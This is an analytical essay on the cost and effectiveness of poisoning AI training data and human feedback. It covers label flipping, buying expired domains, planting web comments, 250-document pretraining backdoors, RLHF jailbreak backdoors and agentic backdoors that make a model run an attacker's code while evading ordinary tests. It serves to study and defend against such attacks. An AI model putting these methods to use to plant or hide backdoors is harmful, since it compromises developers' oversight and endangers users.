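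Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose each of the five raters values a different favourite at 1, the other raters' favourites at about 0, and the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 4.95. But nobody ranks it first, so the lottery always picks one rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1.

This matters more in practice when the raters disagree more. If most want similar answers, following one rater chosen at random will usually give a result close to what most of them want. The theorem also doesn't apply to the median in the formality example, because it assumes that raters might rank the options in any order, while someone who wants 8 always prefers 6 to 5.

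Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport in another way. They treat everything the model will be asked as a list of choices between two answers, and let raters vote on each choice separately. With only two options, a rater can't do better than vote for the one they prefer, and exaggerating has no effect because the vote doesn't record how strong the preference is. Their proof assumes that the developer knows each rater's reported preferences exactly, whereas real labels are noisy. A chatbot also chooses among an enormous number of possible replies, so a developer could apply this method only to questions with two clear sides, such as whether to refuse a request.

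### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that produces a better model but lets raters gain slightly by lying. The developer uses each rater's labels to estimate the weight they give each feature, with a range of weights that the labels would support. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature across raters, which gives a range of possible medians. The developer scores every policy by the least favourable median in that range and picks the policy with the highest score.

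With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is then at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here c is an unspecified constant, d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, and n is the number of comparisons that each rater labels. κᵢ measures how well rater i's comparisons cover the features that a policy might change, and lower values mean better coverage. If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. The remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation error, which can flip the sign of a median.

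Under the formula, the guarantee weakens as features are added. Ignoring the small logarithm, the square root is 0.1 with 10 features and 1,000 comparisons per rater. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 features, which raises the square root to about 2 with the same number of comparisons. Getting back to 0.1 would take about 410,000 comparisons from every rater, or more than three years of full-time work at a minute each. The constant is unknown, so these figures can't be converted into dollars, but they suggest that the cap is useful only when developers describe answers with few features.

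The quality of the chosen policy also suffers. The limit on how far it can fall below the best policy has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters, k, increases. The other grows in proportion to k and shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of comparisons each rater labels. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

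The claim that more raters bring the result closer to the best policy also seems to need an unstated condition. The proof treats the median weight and the average weight as nearly equal in a large group, which is true when tastes are spread symmetrically. Suppose 30% of raters give a feature a weight of +10 and 70% give it −1. The average is +2.3 and the median is −1, however many raters take part, so the method would suppress a feature that is worth having overall. This happens because the median disregards how strongly the 30% favor the feature, which is also how it protects against raters who exaggerate.

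One of the guarantee's three assumptions is that a rater's value is a weighted sum of known features. Someone who likes short answers only when they are correct has no single weight for shortness, so the median of such weights does not describe what people want. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a developer can add a feature for "short and correct", but each addition raises d and loosens the cap.

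The theory also assumes good coverage, meaning that each rater's comparisons provide good data about every policy. Ordinary methods need such data only about the best policy, but a liar might push the model towards any policy. If a rater's comparisons barely touch on some feature, such as the model's attitude to a particular company, the estimate for that feature is imprecise and the limit on what the rater can gain by lying is loose. A paid rater can't exploit this directly, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Users who press feedback buttons choose their own prompts, and the theory doesn't apply to them.

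The least realistic assumption is that the possible policies form a box, meaning that the developer can set each feature at any level without affecting the others. Each feature is then put to a separate vote, and the median prevents raters from gaining by lying, as it did for formality. When features are linked, a rater can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose three raters compare answers A and B from before, and their weights on brevity and politeness are (2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (1, 0.1). The median weights are 1 and 0.8, which favour A by 0.9 to 0.75. The rater with weights (2, 0.8) slightly prefers B, and by claiming not to care about politeness lowers the median weight on politeness to 0.1. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.55. If the developer could offer full brevity and full politeness together, all three raters would want that and none would have a reason to lie. Real answers often involve such trade-offs,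 for example between caution and helpfulness.

### The fewest labels an attacker has to flip

The dishonest rater in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model labels consistently, as if they had different tastes. An attacker who chooses which individual labels to falsify can get by with fewer false labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the minimum number of labels that must be flipped to produce a chosen reward model, which gives the cost C in labels.

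They start from a reward model with n features and N labelled comparisons. The matrix Φ has one column per comparison, holding the difference between the two answers on every feature. The vector θ_O contains the honest labels (1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 if not, or a fraction when several raters disagree). Another vector, θ_A, contains the labels after some attack that is already known to work. The attacker looks for the smallest change ζ to the honest labels that has the same effect:

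minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and −θ_O ≤ ζ ≤ 1 − θ_O

The inequalities keep every label between 0 and 1. The equation works because the labels affect training only through the product Φθ, a list of n numbers, so two sets of labels with the same Φθ produce the same reward model, even if they disagree on thousands of comparisons.

An attacker can flip fewer labels by choosing comparisons where the answers differ more. In a toy case where length is the only feature, the preferred answers in four comparisons are longer by 1, 1, 1 and 3 paragraphs. Flipping the three labels with a difference of 1 changes Φθ by 3, and so does flipping only the label with a difference of 3.

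For the lower bound, let v be the part of the change θ_A − θ_O that the reward model can register, which is Φ†Φ(θ_A − θ_O), where Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of Φ. When cost means the number of flips,

fewest flips ≥ (sum of the squared entries of v) / (largest entry of v, ignoring signs)

In the toy case, v has three entries of −0.25 and one of −0.75. The bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, so nobody could do better than one flip.

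The upper bound is either the cost of the original attack or the cost of a blend between that attack and v, whichever is smaller. The blend can give weight to v only if the attack's labels are all strictly between 0 and 1. With one yes-or-no label per comparison, every label is 0 or 1, so the upper bound is usually no lower than the original attack's cost. In Kusaka and colleagues' simulations, the cost still fell once there were about five times as many labels as features. At that ratio, a reward model with 4,096 features would need roughly 20,000 labels.

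Having few features and many labels helps the attacker, who must satisfy n equations, one per feature, and has N labels to do it with. More labels give the attacker more ways to reach the same result. Adding features makes the attack harder, but it also loosens the pessimistic median's cap on lying.

Kusaka and colleagues then took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers, and used their method to reduce the number of flips. They trained three open models directly on the altered labels.

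| Label collection and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

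The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907, as the theory predicts for a dataset with more labels. The method saved nothing on a collection of only 3,820 comparisons, where the features outnumbered the training labels.

The largest reduction in flips was for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, where the attacker needed about 5,600 instead of 8,040. But the effect also fell by half, so each percentage point of extra length took more flips than before. With Llama-2-7b, each flip had more effect than before on both datasets, although the results on HH-RLHF varied a lot between runs.

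The calculation also assumes an attacker who can see every label, knows the model's features and can flip any label. A paid rater sees only their own share of the labels, so the number of flips applies better to someone who has broken into the database or runs the labelling contractor than to a dishonest rater. A false label takes a rater no more effort than an honest one, and almost the only downside is the risk of losing the job.

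### Charging people for their influence

A developer who can't make lying useless might use payments to deter it. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group that values every answer at least a little, but not all equally, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least.

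Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = others' total value if the group had not taken part − others' total value now

The others' total includes a penalty for moving the model far from its starting point, which this example ignores. When both raters are honest in the brevity and politeness example, rater 1's presence doesn't lower rater 2's value, so rater 1 pays 0 and keeps a value of 0.5. If rater 1 lies and gets answer B, rater 2's value falls from 0.5 to 0, so rater 1 pays 0.5. That leaves rater 1 with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is 0.25 less than from being honest, whereas without the payment the lie would have gained 0.25.

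The guarantee still holds approximately when the reward model has small errors. If the reward model the developer uses differs from the reported one by at most ε on any answer, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For example, with an error of 0.01, seven people can gain at most 0.14.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama 2 7B and two groups, for instance one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. When a group exaggerated its size or its disagreement with the other group, the resulting model became more valuable to it, but the payment it owed rose by more, so honesty was best in every case they report. They tried only those two lies, and they chose the final model from a small set of blends instead of searching all possible models. Calculating exact payments also requires an extra training run for each group. Their suggested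 shortcuts either give up the strict guarantee or sometimes require the developer to pay the groups.

Choosing from a small set avoids a problem that, according to Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), makes VCG unworkable for language models. VCG payments encourage honesty only if the developer finds the exact best outcome, and nobody can do that over all possible replies. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* presents MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence an answer. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, for example, the reply might mention a company that sells lessons. A model writes several candidate replies, each advertiser reports what each reply is worth to it, and the auction picks one at random, favouring replies that advertisers value and that an ordinary model might have written. The payments follow a formula from 1987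 that makes honest reporting each advertiser's best strategy even when the auction considers only a few candidates.

If sellers could buy mentions openly in an auction like this, they would also have less reason to poison data to get them, unless the auction price was high or they wanted the recommendation to look independent.

### Paying raters to be honest

Developers pay most raters and don't charge them. Peer prediction adapts payment rules to this situation by scoring each rater's labels against those of other raters, since nobody can check a matter of taste against a correct answer. It usually guarantees that a rater who expects the others to be honest earns the highest average score by being honest too. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that this guarantee assumes raters value every extra point equally. That assumption fails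 when raters get a bonus for passing some threshold or fear dismissal for a low score.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring and incentive pay for preference raters, but it assumes that raters mean no harm. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise models raters who differ in how committed they are to the work. Such schemes address people who label carelessly to save time, and a modest bonus can be worth more to them than the time saved.

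A bonus is much less effective against a rater with an outside reward, such as a bribe or a strong political aim. Suppose a rater labels 2,000 comparisons and earns 10 cents whenever a label matches another rater's. Suppose also that honest labels match 75% of the time and deliberately reversed labels match 25% of the time. Reversing 100 labels then costs the rater $5 in lost bonuses. To offset a $500 bribe for doing so, the developer would have to raise the bonus to $10 per match. An honest rater would then earn about $15,000 in bonuses, because the developer pays for every matching label while the briber pays only for the reversed ones. Several bribed raters could also reverse the same labels, so that they match one another and still collect the bonus.

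VCG-style payments handle outside rewards better in principle, but only if the rater can report the full value and pay the full charge. Suppose a bribe makes answers A and B worth 5 and 7.5 to rater 1, ten times as much as before. If reports that large are allowed, rater 1 can report honestly, get answer B and pay 0.5 for the loss to rater 2. The scheme has then worked as designed, but the briber has still steered the model. Sun and colleagues put all reported rewards on a common scale, which would hide such a large stake. If rater 1's honest report can show only the old values, it earns 5, while the earlier lie earns 7.5 − 0.5 = 7, so lying is again more profitable.

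The median is more robust in this respect. A rater bribed to push formality towards 8 is in the same position as one who sincerely wants 8, and neither can move the result from 5, however large the bribe. When the guarantee is only approximate, as with the pessimistic median, the possible gain from misreporting still grows with the stake.

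## Experiments on the cost of poisoning web training data

A developer can check a rater's labels and fire the rater, but someone who poisons data by publishing on the web has no job to lose and may remain anonymous. For this attacker, C is mainly the price of putting material where a developer will collect it. Researchers have estimated that price since 2023, and have measured parts of p, though mostly on small models.

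### Buying expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the first price estimate for poisoning web training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which studied large collections of captioned images. Publishers usually release only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and choose which images later users download from it, but the buyer can't change the captions.

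At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten collections. A table in the revised paper, which adds three newer collections, gives lower figures, from about 0.01% to 0.61%. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering addresses and some had expired by then.

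Most of the images that $60 buys are useless to an attacker, because the attack needs images with suitable captions. To test an attack, Carlini and colleagues picked images in LAION-400M whose domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of them in a private copy of the dataset. They then trained an image-recognition model on that copy. The model mislabelled a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, meant to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The useful images would therefore have cost up to $1 each, several hundred times the average price in the $60 estimate.

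After buying domains, an attacker also needs somebody to download the collection. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Users downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month, so an attacker spending $60 a year would have reached about 120 downloads, at 50 cents each. But the attacker can't choose who downloads the collection, and many of these users were probably researchers whose models never reached the public.

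Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They checked two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found only one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The attack had been possible and cheap for years, so finding no attackers suggests that either few people saw much value in it or few had thought of it.

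By the time of the revised paper, six of the collections had added digital fingerprints that let users reject altered images. Users who don't check the fingerprints are as exposed as before. LAION-400M was one of the six, but COYO-700M and the three newer collections were not.

### Getting text into a training set

Developers of language models usually take Wikipedia from official copies, which its operator makes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is still in place when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a copy. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They changed no articles themselves, and they expect real attackers to succeed less often because Wikipedia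 limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 edits into one copy would take about 3,850 attempts within roughly a day, which editors would probably notice.

No single team of editors watches comment sections. In the simulations by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of planted comments survived text extraction and filtering. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with the original ones, so they gave little protection against planted text in particular. If posting a comment costs 10 cents, as assumed earlier, each one that reaches the training set costs about $2.50.

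Spending more doesn't necessarily help an attacker. Graf and colleagues also examined automated web advertising, which lets a buyer place material on thousands of pages at once. The advertisements did not appear in the text that crawlers extract, so an attacker would have gained nothing by buying them.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much planted text it takes to poison one. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each one's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained larger models on more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they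 also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times.

They then gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is how unpredictable the text was. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

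Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it by resuming training of a half-trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

In fine-tuning, far fewer examples were enough. The researchers planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

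attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate by only about 17%. The developer's choice of learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, mattered more. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made little difference.

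The models in these experiments were trained on far less data than commercial ones. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion training tokens for GPT-5.5, at least 38 times as many as the largest models tested. The experiments ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold increase, so applying the result to a model like GPT-5.5 means assuming that the pattern holds over another range almost as wide. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues tried at most 40.

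Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data according to a complicated rule.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would remove them. Gibberish is probably the easiest kind of poison to filter out, and it was the kind that automatic rewriting removed in Graf and colleagues' tests. The 250-document figure is therefore best established for a kind of text that developers may remove before training.

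### A fixed number or a fixed share

Earlier researchers usually described an attack by the share of the training data it needed. If an attack needs a fixed share s of the data, its cost is

C = s × D × c/m

where D is the number of training tokens, m is the number of tokens in a poisoned document and c is the cost of getting one document in. The cost then grows in proportion to the training set. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents K, the cost is

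C = K × c

and the size of the training set drops out. The table compares the two, with c at $2.53 (10 cents a comment and the survival rates above) and m at 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

| Training tokens | 250 documents | 0.001% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | $630 | $3,900 | $390,000 |
| 10 trillion | $630 | $150,000 | $15 million |

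If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays fixed as models grow, C stays the same while V rises, because larger models usually have more users. The attacker also has more places to publish, because developers collect more of the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimated that an attacker could poison 0.27% of one training set through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of it. In a newer collection that Graf and colleagues describe, Wikipedia is 0.067% of the documents. This smaller share removes most of the opportunity for an attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the data, but it matters very little if 250 articles are enough.

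To explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to correct the backdoor. If so, the fixed number may not apply to steering. A seller who wants a model to prefer Boeing to Airbus is competing with everything else on the web about the two companies, and a larger training set contains more of it. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so 250 documents may not be enough for sellers and propagandists.

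Some results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed isn't fixed, even for backdoors. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. The researchers changed only the batch size, which is how many examples the model processes before each adjustment and which an outsider can't see. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the model never answered in German after the trigger. With batches of 256, the highest rates in three runs were 24%, 2% and 24%. The clean data were unusual, however, because they were mostly sequences of numbers. When the researchers replaced all of these with ordinary instructions, the backdoor disappeared. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also argues that no single scaling rule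 holds in all training conditions.

### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to a summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Even if that means 4.8 percentage points rather than a relative increase, it is only about one extra harmful answer per 21 such prompts. But the attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject of the misinformation.

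*Data Poisoning*, by the software company AMPLYFI, summarises the study and puts the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. This figure is less informative than the prices for web domains, because Alber and colleagues inserted the false text directly into the training data. Their experiment shows how the text affects a model trained on it, but doesn't measure the cost of getting it past a crawler and filters. At the assumed price for comments, poisoning 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set would cost about $150,000, even if writing the text were free.

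The attacker may have an easier route, since AMPLYFI also reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile, a public training collection, come from parts open to tampering, such as Common Crawl. False medical claims are also harder to filter than gibberish because they read like normal prose. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss fluent false statements for the same reason.

A company selling an unproven treatment could profit if a model recommended it, but it is harder to say who would pay for general medical misinformation. The harm to patients could be far larger than V.

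### What survives later training

Developers fine-tune a model on clean examples before release, so an attack on pretraining data pays only if its effect outlasts that. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They tried four attacks:

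- A trigger that makes the model write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions also survived, and larger models leaked more.
- False beliefs and product preferences survived without any trigger.
- A trigger that makes the model obey harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after fine-tuning.

The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, or 1 million, were poisoned. That is about twice as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of training data for every model size, so their experiments could not show whether an attack requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount of poisoned data.

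Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor was less persistent. In Pythia, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, which cut the attack success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. When they put the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples removed nearly all of the effect.

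In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* a much more dangerous backdoor that survived later training. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's code when the trigger appeared. The later training used only clean data and included three stages of the kind that developers use.

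The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that the targeted user's own requests would contain. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in front of the agent. This measure suits an attacker who needs one success among many users. An attacker with a single chance has worse odds, because a 92.7% rate over 32 tries is consistent with a success rate as low as 8% per try.

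The attack was more effective on larger models. With the naturally occurring trigger, the rate was 13.1% at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that brand preferences faded more in larger models.

One possible explanation for the differences is that later training mostly removes behaviour that its examples contradict. Safety training includes thousands of harmful requests, so it overwrites a backdoor that makes a model obey them, but it almost never includes the trigger for gibberish or for a hidden command. This fits the results of Zhang, Souly and Hu and their colleagues, but doesn't explain why the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded, since their fine-tuning examples probably rarely mentioned aircraft makers. Those preferences may have been weaker to begin with.

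Hu and colleagues also found that their backdoor was hard to notice. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and, when the trigger was absent, ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. A developer who relies on performance scores would miss the backdoor, which lowers q.

| Study | Price of access | Amount tested | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
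| Carlini and colleagues | Up to $1,000 for web domains | 1,000 images | Chosen picture mislabelled 60% of the time, or flagged as indecent over 90% | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Not measured | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | Gibberish after a trigger at every model size | Not tested for gibberish; a German backdoor fell almost to zero |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo | Not measured | 50 to 90 examples | German answers over 80% of the time | Below 30% after about 100 corrective examples |
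| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured | 0.1% of tokens; 0.001% for gibberish | Up to 100% gibberish; leaked instructions; false beliefs | Three of four attacks survived |
| Alber and colleagues | Under $1,000, according to AMPLYFI | 0.001% of tokens | 4.8% more harmful medical answers | Fine-tuning did not reliably prevent it, according to AMPLYFI |
| Graf and colleagues | About 25 posted comments per surviving one | 0.1% of tokens | Clear shift towards the planted brand | Under 15% of the shift kept in larger models |
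| Hu and colleagues | Not measured | 0.1% of tokens | Agent runs the attacker's code | Survived: 92.7% or 10.5% within 32 tries, depending on the trigger |

### A break-even value for 250 documents

If an attacker wants to plant the gibberish backdoor in a commercial model through web comments, the cost C is the $630 calculated earlier for 6,300 comments. With no penalty, the break-even value is C/p, or $630/p.

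An optimistic attacker might assign a probability of 0.9 to each of the three steps: the comments get past the filters, the model learns the backdoor (as all of Souly and colleagues' models did), and the backdoor survives later training (as Zhang and colleagues found). The probability that all three succeed, p, is then 0.73, and V* is about $860.

A pessimist might put the chance of each step at 0.1, expecting that the developer rewrites or filters out gibberish, that 250 documents are too few for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and that the later training is more thorough than in the experiments. Then p is 0.001 and V* is $630,000. The published results don't rule out either set of chances, but neither set was measured.

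C is also uncertain, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and would have to post roughly 212,000 at a cost of $21,000.

| Cost | Break-even value if p = 0.73 | Break-even value if p = 0.001 |
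|---|---|---|
| $630 | $860 | $630,000 |
| $21,000 | $29,000 | $21 million |

The break-even value rises by a factor of about 33 when the cost C goes from low to high, and by a factor of about 730 when p goes from high to low. The uncertainty about C is also easier to reduce, because researchers can look up prices and run open data pipelines. To estimate p for a commercial model, they would need to know the developer's private filters and training settings.

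V is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could stop AI systems from using its pages by adding a trigger that makes them produce gibberish. But a publisher can ask crawlers to stay away at almost no cost, and although some ignore the request, few publishers would pay $630,000 for a backdoor. Most other attackers would gain nothing from making a model produce gibberish.

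Someone who could run code on thousands of computers might gain millions of dollars, but the attack may cost more than $630. Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens to get their 92.7% result, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At the same price per document, that would cost about $150,000. Their backdoor still worked some of the time with 500,000 tokens, or about 300 documents. If a commercial model were equally vulnerable, the attack could cost less than $1,000.

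## Experiments on poisoning human feedback

A person who labels answers for a developer doesn't have to get past a crawler and filters, as someone who posts web comments does, so p(in) is close to 1 unless somebody checks the labels. The attacker's main problem is supplying enough poisoned labels. Researchers have estimated how many it takes by poisoning preference data for models they trained themselves.

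### Backdoors planted by a paid rater

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who wants a secret word to switch off a model's safety training. The rater writes harmful requests, adds the word to each, and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic and Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

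Few false labels were needed to corrupt the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on clean data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the labels (212) were false, the model did so in only 42.5% of pairs that contained the secret word, and when 5% were false, in 28%. Accuracy on pairs without the word did not fall, so a developer running ordinary tests would not have noticed the attack.

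The backdoor appeared in the final model only when 5% of the labels (about 2,130) were false, ten times as many as it took to break the reward model. An attack at 3% succeeded if the developer trained for two rounds instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned only requests about murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other subjects, however. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the labels may be impractical for a real attacker.

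The reward model learns directly from the labels, but the main model learns from its own answers, which the rater doesn't control. If the main model never writes a harmful answer to a request containing the secret word, the reward model can't reward one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest raters often disagree.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how often the attacker's desired answer has to appear in the data. They planted praise or criticism of six names, including Coca Cola and Pfizer, in two public collections of preference data, adding 2,000 pairs of answers to one (4.6%) and 3,500 to the other (1%). A rater usually can't add finished pairs to a dataset, as this attacker does. In 80% to 95% of comparisons, on average, the poisoned reward models scored a planted reply higher than the reply people had originally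 liked best. Clean reward models already did so more than 60% of the time in the second collection, so the poison caused only part of the effect there.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a model with 11 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the name with the intended slant kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. It ended up in at least 95% of answers in 10 of 12 cases, while criticism stayed at 3% or less in five cases.

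Every attack succeeded if the model already mentioned the name with the right slant in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. If answers are independent, a rate of 5.3% gives an 82% chance that at least one of 32 answers contains such a mention. A rate of 0.5% gives only a 15% chance, so the reward model would usually have no such answer to select. With one exception, the reward model also had to prefer the planted replies at least 83% of the time.

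A seller would gain less from this attack than these success rates suggest, because a developer would quickly notice an assistant that praised Coca-Cola in almost every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test an attack that limits the praise to relevant questions.

### Longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a collection of about 330,000 comparisons to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers. The attack had a small effect on the reward model, which went from preferring the longer of two answers 41.5% of the time to 50.2%. The effect on the final model was larger. It wrote a longer answer than a clean model on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew by 36%, from 63 to 86 tokens. This is probably because a model's answers always vary in length, so reinforcement learning always has a longer one to reward. It would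 have fewer chances to reinforce a backdoor that breaks safety rules, because the model seldom writes the answers this requires.

Kusaka and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be a rater who can change labels but not prompts or answers. Wang and colleagues' attacker also changes only labels, but needs to see the whole collection to find the flips that add the most length and do the least damage to safety. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped randomly chosen pairs in which the rejected answer was longer, the final model wrote longer answers on 57% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. A rater who sees only their own batch would probably do no better than random selection.

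It is also hard to say who would pay to make a model's answers longer. Many developers charge by the token, so the extra length mostly benefits the company that sells the model, which can lengthen answers without bribing a rater.

### Newer training methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO by flipping a random 4% to 5% of the labels. When they flipped the labels with the most influence on training, 0.5% was enough for a similar effect. But to find those labels they had to train a clean copy of the model on the full dataset, and a paid rater would have neither the model nor the dataset. The most influential labels also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama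 2 and the other two models tested.

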